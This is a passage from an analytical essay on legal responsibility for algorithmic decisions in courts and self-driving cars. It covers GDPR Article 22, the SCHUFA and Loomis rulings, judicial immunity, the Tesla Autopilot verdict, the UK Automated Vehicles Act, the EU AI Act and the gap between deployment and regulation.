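European law approaches the problem through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human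 step in. A separate EU directive places a similar restriction on police and criminal courts.

Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by hiring someone to approve whatever the computer produces. The guidelines require that person to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

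Responsibility is harder to assign when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the decisions. However, a lender in that position generally would not have the information needed to explain the score.

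The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the EU court's first interpretation of Article 22.

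Wisconsin's test depends on one judge's stated reasons, whereas the EU test depends on what usually happens to people who get a low score. Careful wording can satisfy Wisconsin's test much more easily than the EU test. The Public Safety Assessment in Dane County would probably count as real assistance under the EU test, because the judge rejected almost half of its recommendations for cash bail.

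But a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the score determines the decisions. A loan officer who studied every file might agree with a good score 95% of the time. As with the AI Arbitrator's drafts, a court would need to know what the officer would decide without the score. Few banks or courts run trials like Dane County's that could show this. The EU judges also did not say how much a decision must depend on a score to depend on it "strongly".

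The ruling did not outlaw credit scores either, but left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised them. Article 22 may also change, because the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of a wider reform of digital law. A draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop that amendment, according to the digital rights group EDRi, which welcomed the omission (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). Governments were still negotiating the reform in June 2026, according to a note from the Council of the EU.

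### Oversight as an excuse

Both tests assume that a human can supervise an algorithm properly if the law requires it. Green (2021) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. After surveying 41 such policies, he argues that people are mostly unable to provide the supervision the policies assign to them. He thinks the policies also do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can point to the human in charge, adopt a tool it should have rejected, and "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

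The Loomis ruling fits this argument quite well. The justices knew that nobody had validated COMPAS in Wisconsin and that studies disagreed about its accuracy and fairness. They could have required the state to test it before any judge used it at sentencing, but they relied on warnings instead, which leave each judge to work out how much to discount the score. A judge who reads that "some studies" have raised questions about race still doesn't know whether to treat an 8 out of 10 as a 7 or a 5.

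Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that people can supervise the algorithm as proposed. The public would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the tool.

The best reply to Green is that imperfect supervision can still be much better than none. If Wisconsin legislators had concluded from Green's argument that supervision was pointless and removed the judge, defendants in Dane County would probably have been worse off, because the tool alone was harsher.

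That is a good reason to keep the judge, but it doesn't justify adopting the tool. A county can leave decisions to judges and still require evidence that a score improves them. Dane County would have struggled to provide it, since its trial found no detectable benefit. A drawback of Green's proposal is that a county can't always get good evidence about a tool without trying it on real cases. A randomised trial with an end date would be a reasonable exception.

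### Blaming the nearest human

A human supervisor can also take the blame for failures that other people caused. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this to the part of a car that collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it by shifting blame to an operator who had little control over the system. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, though the machines had given them confusing information.

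The Tempe prosecution, in which the safety driver faced charges and Uber did not, only partly fits this pattern. The driver had no say in Uber's engineering choices but could have watched the road, so it was reasonable to hold the driver responsible for not watching. But the driver's responsibility does not settle who was responsible for the car's design.

The idea applies less well to most judges, who have time to read the file and can usually ignore the software. The acting judge in the Johannesburg school dispute, for example, was responsible for checking the cases he cited, even if a tool suggested them. The idea would apply better to a magistrate who has three minutes for each bail hearing and has been told to check every score. If a released defendant committed a serious crime, the public would probably blame the magistrate before blaming whoever set the timetable.

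### Suing a judge

The usual remedy for a bad ruling is an appeal, which can work when AI caused the error. A Georgia appeal court overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on fake cases, according to the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew their own faulty rulings after litigants pointed out the errors. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal judge, told the journal that lawyers get sanctioned for such mistakes, but a judge's mistakes become law.

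An appeal can replace the decision, but it does not make the judge liable for the harm. T. Matthew Phillips tried to sue a judge in a case that began with his divorce in Nevada. Yona reports in *No Can Sue* that the state judge, Mari Parlade, rejected five of his motions together because they lacked a required heading, "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips said that they had the heading, though not in capital letters. He inferred that software had searched for the capitals and that Parlade had not checked the result.

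This was weak evidence, since a tired clerk could make the same mistake. Phillips was also an unpromising litigant for a test case. In the *Order to Show Cause* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, a magistrate judge counted at least ten federal lawsuits that Phillips had filed alleging misconduct connected with state courts. Phillips had won none of them.

The federal court dismissed his claim on 12 August 2026, in *Phillips v. Parlade*. Phillips had argued that a judge who hands over the whole decision performs no "judicial act" and so loses the immunity that protects such acts. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, quotes the court's answer at length. American courts decide whether an act is judicial by considering whether:

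- it is a normal function of a judge;
- it took place in the judge's chambers;
- the dispute concerned a case before that judge;
- it arose from dealings with the judge in an official capacity.

The court held that "Issuing a judicial ruling is clearly a normal judicial function", that the dispute concerned a case before Parlade, and that Phillips had not alleged that anything happened outside her chambers. He had also cited no authority for his claim that she had acted in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction", the other exception to immunity. Immunity would have protected her even if she had used AI, and the court never decided whether she had. Berman notes that nothing in the ruling supports the allegation.

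On this reasoning, immunity depends on the kind of act, not on who or what did the thinking. This is sensible, because if an allegation of AI use were enough to remove immunity, anyone who lost a case could make one, and judges would spend their time defending themselves. However, it also means that a judge who really did delegate everything would still be immune from a lawsuit. The ruling comes from one federal trial court, so other courts need not follow it, but most probably would because it applies a long-established doctrine.

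The ruling settles only whether Phillips could sue, so it does not give judges permission to outsource their decisions. Interim guidance for the US federal courts cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog. The courts' administrative office said it does not systematically track incidents involving AI, so nobody knows how well judges follow the advice.

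Higher courts can also criticise a judge in public, which may embarrass the judge but gives the litigants nothing. In February 2026, a federal appeal court in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott* remarked on a newspaper interview in which the trial judge had described using AI on a Texas election case. The court wasn't sure he meant this case, but the Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) shows that it still quoted Senator Chuck Grassley's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

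### Dividing the blame for a crash

After a crash, an injured person can sue both the driver and the carmaker, and a jury can divide the fault between them. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot steering. Autopilot is a supervised driving system, so McGee had to watch the road, but he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction, past a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

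In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's control of its speed. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had led them to trust it too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for the victims' losses | $129 million |
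| Tesla's 33% share of that | About $43 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | About $243 million |

McGee had settled with the victims separately. In February 2026 the trial judge refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, and Tesla has said it will appeal. An appeals court could still reduce the damages or order a new trial.

The Miami verdict shows that a manufacturer can be liable even when the driver was obviously careless. Tesla bore 33% of the fault, but with punitive damages it owed far more than the victims' entire losses. This gives carmakers a strong financial reason to monitor drivers better and to limit where such systems work. But one jury's verdict does not bind the next, and juries don't have to explain their percentages, so nobody outside the jury room knows whether the 33% was for the car's design, Tesla's advertising, or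 both. A judge does give reasons to a convicted defendant like Loomis, though the defendant receives no damages.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has tried to decide most of these questions before a crash happens. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally without a human monitoring it. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make Britain's roads safer overall.

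This is a higher standard than matching the average driver. Suppose that careless drivers cover 10% of all miles but cause half of all crashes. Careful drivers then cause the other half of crashes over 90% of the miles, so their crash rate is about 56% of the average. A self-driving car would need 44% fewer crashes than average to match them. Nobody has a reliable list of careful drivers, so regulators will have to estimate this figure, and a company might prefer a different estimate.

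The Act divides responsibility by role.

| Role | Who it is | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Usually the carmaker or software developer | Making sure that the car keeps driving safely and legally |
| User-in-charge | A person in the driving seat who could take over | Insurance, roadworthiness, seat belts, and driving after a handover |
| Licensed operator | A company that runs trips with no user-in-charge | Overseeing the trips and dealing with problems such as breakdowns |

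While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge has immunity from prosecution for how it drives. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the authorised company or suspend its authorisation. A company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information it should have disclosed. The immunity ends if the car signals the user-in-charge to take over and the time allowed for doing so runs out.

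Under an earlier law, from 2018, when a self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. An injured cyclist, for example, does not have to wait for proof of who was at fault or argue with the manufacturer about the car's source code.

The Act should prevent the clearest kind of moral crumple zone, since a passenger who was legally allowed to look away cannot be prosecuted for doing so. It offers less protection at the handover, where a driver who gets a warning too late to understand the traffic may become responsible for a crash that the software made almost unavoidable. That protection depends heavily on how much warning time regulators require. The immunity also doesn't cover supervised systems like Autopilot, whose drivers remain fully responsible, so the Act restricts advertising that could make people think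 such a car drives itself.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of it depends on detailed regulations. In 2025 the government announced that it would bring forward permits for small-scale taxi and bus pilots to spring 2026 and aimed to have the whole system in place in the second half of 2027. Nobody in a driving seat can benefit from the immunity until the government authorises a car under the Act.

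### Are judges harsher on self-driving cars?

Even clear liability rules leave judges much discretion, and judges may not treat human and machine drivers alike. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) tested this in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* with 967 sitting American trial judges. Each judge read about an accident that either a person or a self-driving car had caused. In one experiment the judges assessed fault, and in the other they set compensation for the injury.

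In Rachlinski and Wistrich's study, judges assigned more responsibility to a self-driving car than to a human driver for an otherwise identical accident, and they awarded more compensation to the self-driving car's victim. Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that judges are biased against the technology. They discuss several possible causes, including a preference for what is normal or natural, hostility to companies, and a special dislike of being harmed by something that was supposed to protect us.

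The result on compensation is the stronger evidence of bias, because compensation is supposed to match the victim's loss, and a broken leg costs the same whether a person or software was driving. Hostility to companies can't easily explain the difference, because the defendant was the same in both versions of that experiment. A judge could, however, have a principled reason to be stricter about fault when software is driving, because thousands of other cars may have the same defect and a company can fix them all.

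These cases were hypothetical, and the judges took part before driverless taxis became familiar in several American cities. In a real trial, lawyers would argue about the car's safety record, and an appeal court could reduce an excessive award. In many American cases, juries set the damages, as they did in Miami. The judges' reactions may therefore have changed, or may matter less in practice than the experiments suggest.

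Rachlinski and Wistrich worry that extra liability could delay a technology that saves lives. That risk depends on how large the bias is compared with the gain in safety. Suppose human drivers cause 100 injuries over a certain distance, at $100,000 each, for a total of $10 million. If self-driving cars cause 40 injuries over the same distance and courts award 50% more for each, the total is $6 million, and the safer cars are still cheaper to insure. The advantage would disappear only if courts awarded two and a half times as much per injury. A modest bias would therefore be unfair to the companies but wouldn't necessarily keep safer cars off the road, though it could if the cars were only slightly safer than human drivers.

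Liability could eventually fall on people who choose not to use an algorithm. Economou points to the *T. J. Hooper* case of the 1930s, in which a court held a company responsible for losing two barges in a storm because it had not equipped its boats with radios. He asks whether a person who chooses to drive could one day face more liability than one who takes a statistically safer self-driving car. That would be a big step from *T. J. Hooper*, because fitting a radio did not require the captain to give up command. A court might more easily start by blaming a driver who had switched off automatic emergency braking.

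## Why does deployment run ahead of law and ethical debate?

Eric Loomis and the victims of the Key Largo crash went to court over systems that were in use before anyone had written specific rules for them. The deployment gap is the time between a system's first use on real people and agreement on the rules and public reasons that should govern it. This gap has lasted years for some algorithms in courts and cars, but driverless taxis in California had to meet state rules before carrying paying passengers.

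### How long each gap lasted

The length of a gap depends on what counts as a rule. The table uses the first enforceable ruling, order or regulation that dealt specifically with the technology. It leaves out guidance and general law, such as negligence.

| System and place | First use | First binding rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS risk scores, Wisconsin | 2012 (statewide) | July 2016, the *Loomis* ruling | About 4 years |
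| Language models in judges' chambers, Colombia | January 2023 (first known ruling) | August 2024, Constitutional Court ruling | 18 months |
| Supervised driving, United States | October 2015 (Tesla's Autopilot) | June 2021, federal order to report crashes | 5 years 8 months |
| Driverless taxis, United States | October 2020 (Waymo opens to the public in Phoenix) | June 2021, the same federal order | 8 months |
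| Driverless taxis, California | June 2022 (first paid rides) | April 2018, state permit rules | None, as the rules came 4 years earlier |

The federal figures understate how far law lags behind deployment, because the 2021 order only requires companies to report crashes. Eleven years after Autopilot's release, no federal standard sets how well a supervised or driverless system must drive. The length of the lag also depends on the starting point. Illinois parole officials used points-based predictions in the 1930s, but Indiana's supreme court, one of the first to rule on risk scores at sentencing, did so only in 2010.

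In Wisconsin, judges sentenced Loomis and others using scores that carried none of the warnings the state's supreme court later required. Nobody knows how many sentences would have been different with the warnings. The outcome was better in Colombia, where Judge Juan Manuel Padilla ruled for an autistic boy in a case where he also asked ChatGPT whether the boy's insurer could charge for his therapy. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process because Padilla had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot.

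People have died on the road while the law lagged behind deployment. Joshua Brown died in Florida in May 2016 when neither he nor his car, which was on Autopilot, braked for a truck crossing the highway. In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for, but its recommendations are not binding. Naibel Benavides Leon died 19 months later, on a road that her family's lawyers said Autopilot was not designed for. She might well have survived if the recommendation had been binding.

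Early rules do not prevent every injury. Nusca recalls that in San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck. Cruise had the permits it needed. Because California required those permits, it could suspend them, and it did so within a month.

### Fast technology and late knowledge

The American law professor Gary Marchant calls the usual explanation the pacing problem. Technology changes quickly, while legislatures, regulators and courts follow slow procedures that may be getting slower. Language models fit this explanation well. ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022, and a judge was quoting it two months later.

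The speed of technological change does not explain well why the use of risk scores ran ahead of the law. A nine-item checklist is not a fast-moving technology, and American courts had decades to make rules for such tools. The explanation fits supervised driving somewhat better because the software changes every few months, but the basic difficulty of having a bored human watch a capable machine has been familiar since the 1980s.

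David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, offered a different explanation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people and institutions depend on it, and changing it is expensive.

San Francisco's power cut and the Dane County trial both illustrate the first half of the dilemma. A handful of test cars would never have overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistants, so the problem appeared only once hundreds of cars were on the streets. The Dane County trial enrolled its first cases in 2017, and its full results came out in 2024, so a county that wanted good evidence about the PSA had to use it on defendants and wait seven years.

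But ignorance explains only part of each gap. People with the power to act were also slow to respond to evidence that already existed. After 2017, US regulators had the NTSB's findings on Autopilot but set no limits on where drivers could use it. By 2023, San Francisco's fire department was publicly complaining that driverless cars were getting in its way, more than two years before the power cut.

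Entrenchment, the second half of the dilemma, varies more than Collingridge's account suggests. New Jersey built its 2017 bail reform around the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and could not drop the score without redesigning the system, whereas a county that only gives judges a printout of the score could stop immediately.

Some of the ethical debate came before deployment, but much of it concerned the wrong problem. Philosophers and engineers were arguing about whom a driverless car should hit years before Waymo opened to the public, and Germany's ethics commission reported in 2017. There was far less discussion of how many remote assistants a fleet needs, or what a driverless taxi should do when a fire engine is behind it. Similarly, legal scholars debated robot judges while clerks were trying out chatbots in chambers that had no policy on them.

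### Cars without pedals

American regulation lets a manufacturer sell a car without prior government approval. NHTSA sets performance requirements, and each carmaker certifies that its own vehicles meet them. In the EU, an authority must approve a vehicle before it goes on sale, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains.

Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, shows what self-certification allows. Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of them on 3 September 2026, and told NHTSA that the cars met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. According to its opening notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and will examine the data behind Tesla's certification and how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to a car without controls.

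A legal standard for brake pedals could require every car to have one, or only require that any brake pedal work in a certain way. Under the American system, a company can act on its own interpretation and carry passengers while the regulator considers whether that interpretation is right.

Zoox, a driverless taxi company owned by Amazon, tried this first. In July 2022 it certified its own vehicle, which also lacks a steering wheel and pedals, and NHTSA opened an investigation in March 2023. Korosec (2025), in *Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis*, reports that the agency closed the investigation in August 2025 and allowed Zoox to demonstrate the vehicles on public roads. To charge for rides, Zoox then needed a further exemption from standards including those for rear visibility, brakes and crash protection. NHTSA (2026) published the application in March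 and gave the public until 10 April to comment.

The agency granted the exemption from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, according to the official notice. Smart Cities Dive reports that the exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year, with extra federal oversight. Zoox still had to satisfy state regulators in Nevada and California before it could charge passengers there.

After its own certification, Zoox waited four years for federal permission to run a paid service, while Tesla started without asking for an exemption. If Tesla's certification stands, other companies will learn that applying for permission puts them behind competitors. Commercial competition does most to widen the gap between deployment and law in cases like this, because a cautious company loses time to a bold one unless the regulator treats them alike.

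Investors can punish a bold launch too. Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla's shares fell nearly 6% the day after the launch, which wiped out the previous day's gain. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on driverless taxis in 2024, a little over a year after the San Francisco crash. But companies face these penalties only if a problem becomes public.

Competition explains much less about deployment in courts. A charitable foundation developed the PSA and gives it away, and judges don't compete for customers. It is more relevant that courts have had nothing like vehicle approval. American carmakers must at least certify that their products meet a standard, but no such standard existed for COMPAS when Wisconsin adopted it.

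### Secrecy, backlogs and free chatbots

Trade secrecy makes it harder to write rules, because legislators can't easily regulate systems they can't examine. Wisconsin's justices had to rule on COMPAS without knowing how it weighted its inputs. Driverless car companies refused to tell a senator how often their cars need help. Even where companies must report crashes, regulators depend on them to do so promptly. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had identified numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes.

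Deployment can run ahead of law and ethical debate even when an algorithm isn't secret. Anyone can read the formula for the Public Safety Assessment, but counties adopted it before they knew whether it improved decisions.

Court backlogs create a demand for faster tools that has no close equivalent in autonomous driving. A court with a five-year queue has a strong reason to try software that drafts rulings, even while people are still debating its use. But long queues don't always lead to permissive rules. India has tens of millions of pending cases, and its draft regulations would ban AI from reaching judgments. Backlogs also can't explain why American federal judges use AI mostly for research, which accounts for only a small part of the delay in a case.

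A better explanation for why courts use language models before law and ethical debate have addressed them is that a judge can start using one without anyone's approval. When a county adopts a risk score, officials have to choose it, set up a table of recommendations and train staff. Each step gives someone a chance to object. A judge needs only a browser to use a chatbot, and a new AI feature may appear in a legal database the court already pays for. Many American chambers have no policy on either.

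Carnat points out that generative systems also do more kinds of work than older court software, with less scrutiny of their training data. A court that approves a chatbot for summarising documents has, in practice, also supplied a tool that can write the judgment. The nearest equivalent in driving is a software update that gives an existing car new abilities overnight, though in that case a regulator can identify the carmaker and order it to reverse the update.

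### Rules that arrived in 2026

California regulated driverless cars early, but its rules left out some ordinary situations, such as traffic tickets, which police had no clear way to give to a car with no driver. The state passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024, and since July 2026 it has allowed officers to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company operating the car. The company must pass the notice on to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls its permits. That may matter more than a fine, since a company can pay tickets out of its fares but can't operate without a permit.

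A second California rule penalises companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The rule deals with the worst failures, such as a car stranded across a fire station's exit. But it does little about shorter delays, which are probably the most common and can still be fatal, since a patient in cardiac arrest can die in a few minutes.

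The DMV acted much faster when it used a power it already had. Waymo had offered freeway trips in California since November 2025 and had already paused them once, in May 2026, after its cars entered construction zones. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November 2026. The DMV's freeway ban took effect six days later. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" and that Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt in the closure. This is one of the better examples of law keeping up, because regulators acted before anyone was injured there.

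Federal legislation has moved slowly for political reasons as much as technical ones. The House of Representatives passed a bill on driverless cars in 2017, but the Senate never did. A new version, the SELF DRIVE Act, would set safety standards, override state laws on driverless cars and allow cars without manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House panel advanced it 12 to 11 in February 2026. One of the bill's two sponsors, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

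The main dispute is over who should make the rules. Companies want one national law instead of fifty state laws, while opponents fear losing state protections before a federal replacement works. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called some proposals "anti-consumer gifts to industry". California's freeway ban gives opponents a good argument, because a federal law that removed such state powers would have had to provide an equally quick alternative.

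Lawmakers have agreed more easily on trucks. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes a bill that, despite the title, had passed only a House committee, by 62 votes to 2. The bill would give the transport department two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one. Remote and fallback drivers would have to be in the United States. *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that Representative Kevin Mullin has separately proposed national standards to keep driverless cars from impeding emergency crews.

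NHTSA could set performance standards without new legislation, but American law requires them to be objective. A regulator can measure stopping distance on a test track much more easily than reasonable care around a school bus. NHTSA says the standards it has begun to develop would be the first in the world for automated driving to meet this requirement. Some of the delay therefore comes from the difference between a precise rule and a standard such as reasonable care, since the parts of driving that need the most judgment are the hardest to test objectively.

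The United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, more than five years after Waymo opened to the public. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must run a safety management system and present a safety case, an organised argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. This avoids writing a test for every situation, but the approving authority must judge whether a risk is reasonable.

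The UN rules will not automatically bind American carmakers. The forum prepared a parallel technical regulation for countries that, like the United States, don't use the UN's system of vehicle approval. According to the law firm Sidley (2026), this regulation takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking.

### Courts and cars under the EU's AI Act

The EU tried to close the gap in advance with the AI Act, a general law on AI. The Act treats software that helps a judge research facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how their systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. Arbitration tools are also high-risk if their results have legal effects for the parties, so a European version of the AI Arbitrator would probably be included.

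Recital 61 of the Act states that AI may support judges but that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law and guides its interpretation but is not itself enforceable. The binding duties apply to the tool's design and use, and don't directly prohibit a judge from signing a draft without reading it.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of which court tools count.

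| High-risk | Outside the category, or exempt |
|---|---|
| Drafting a judgment's reasoning or decision | Improving the style of a judge's own draft |
| Drafting decisions in small claims | Transcribing hearings |
| Selecting precedents that fit the facts and suggesting how they apply | Searching case law by keyword |
| Recommending whether a claim is admissible | Sorting new claims by type |

The Commission would also exempt software that checks a judge's finished draft against the file and points out facts the draft doesn't address. This sensibly favours using software as a backup after a human has decided. Exempting a tool that builds a chronology from the evidence is more doubtful. Such a tool draws no conclusions, but a judge may never notice an event it omits.

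The Act's bigger weakness is that it classifies a system by its intended purpose. Someone who sells a drafting tool to courts intends a high-risk use, while the developer of a general chatbot does not. The Act can treat whoever puts a general system to a high-risk use as its provider, with all a provider's duties, but a regulator seems unlikely to enforce this against an individual judge who uses a chatbot.

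Cars fall mainly under vehicle approval law. *Article 109* of the AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, amends the EU's vehicle safety regulation. It requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Carmakers therefore deal with one approval system instead of two, but how much of the AI Act applies to cars depends on those rules.

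In July 2026 the European Union postponed the duties for court tools by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The deadline for high-risk AI in certain other regulated products moved to 2 August 2028. Neither date applies to the Commission's duty on cars, because Article 109 has applied since 27 July 2026.

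A tool already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A supplier that introduced a drafting tool for courts in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years before it had to comply. A similar tool for private arbitrators might never have to, if its design stayed the same. Language models change often, so few suppliers will be able to rely on this exemption for long, but it still gives them a reason to sell early. Europe's legislators anticipated the problem, but the gap still opened because the people responsible for turning the law into working standards fell behind.

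### The case for deploying first

Some people think the gap is smaller and less harmful than it looks. They argue that general law already applies, that early rules can keep bad designs in use, and that delaying safer self-driving cars leads to more deaths.

General law applies to driving systems even where no specific rule does. The Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for the Key Largo crash although no federal standard covered Autopilot, and manufacturers must recall defective cars even if no rule addresses the defect. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash. General law is a much weaker check on judges, who are immune from lawsuits and whose use of AI is hard to detect.

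There is good evidence that rules can lock in existing designs. Federal standards written for human drivers now hinder cars that don't need mirrors or wipers because no person has to see the road. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that NHTSA has begun eight rulemakings in a year to update such standards, while the old ones stay in force. Similarly, a court that had written detailed AI rules in 2022 would have covered risk scores but missed chatbots.

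This is a reason to regulate results instead of parts. The law firm Baker Donelson sees American policy moving towards proof of overall safety, with conditions on each permission. Rules about who must be told, who keeps records and who can stop a system would also have stayed useful as the technology changed, because they don't depend on how it works.

The argument that delay leads to more deaths is strong for Waymo. Its cars drove four million miles a week in early 2026, or about 208 million miles a year at that rate. On Waymo's figures, human drivers would have about 44 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, and Waymo's cars about two. If each driverless mile replaced a human one, a year's delay would therefore mean roughly 42 more such crashes. Carney's (2026) column *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* blames lawyers who profit from crashes for holding back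 safer cars. Whatever the lawyers' motives, delay also harms people, though no one can identify which people.

However, this argument depends on evidence that a new company doesn't yet have. Suppose a company runs 50 cars, each covering as many miles as a typical Waymo. To show with 95% confidence that they cause fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, the company would need about 14 million miles without such a crash, which would take four years. With 1,000 cars, it would take about ten weeks. A regulator who allows only a tiny fleet may therefore learn too slowly to help anyone, but a large fleet exposes many more people before anyone knows whether the cars are safer.

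A staged permit eases this problem. Among human drivers, injury crashes of any severity are about 18 times as common as serious ones, so 50 cars could provide useful early evidence in about three months. The regulator could then let the fleet grow if the milder crashes were rare. This works only if the company reports its crashes and mileage promptly.

In courts, the harm from delay is harder to show. The Dane County trial found no detectable benefit from the PSA, so a county that waited for the results lost nothing measurable. The simulated gains at bail and the hope of cheaper rulings justify trials, but they are not yet comparable to Waymo's record.

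Some harm is also irreversible. A court can correct a fake citation in a custody ruling, but it can't give back the months someone spent in jail because of an inaccurate risk score, and no verdict could undo Benavides Leon's death. The more permanent the harm, the stronger the case for requiring evidence before deployment. That doesn't always favour keeping humans in control, since the deaths human drivers cause are also irreversible.

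Deployed systems also differ in how easily they can be withdrawn. Driverless taxis are easier to withdraw because one company controls the fleet, so California could take Waymo off its freeways in days. Supervised driving systems are in millions of private cars whose owners have paid for them and may resist losing them. AI drafting tools could become even harder to withdraw. If a court cut its staff because judges wrote faster with AI, it could not simply switch the software off, and clerks who had never drafted a ruling unaided might not be able to take over.

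Zoox's exemption is a useful model for courts because it ends on a fixed date. A court could approve a drafting tool for two years, keep enough staff to work without it, and have some judges decide comparable cases unaided. Approval would lapse unless the results justified renewing it. The tool's supporters would therefore have to produce the evidence, rather than critics having to prove harm after the court had come to depend on it.
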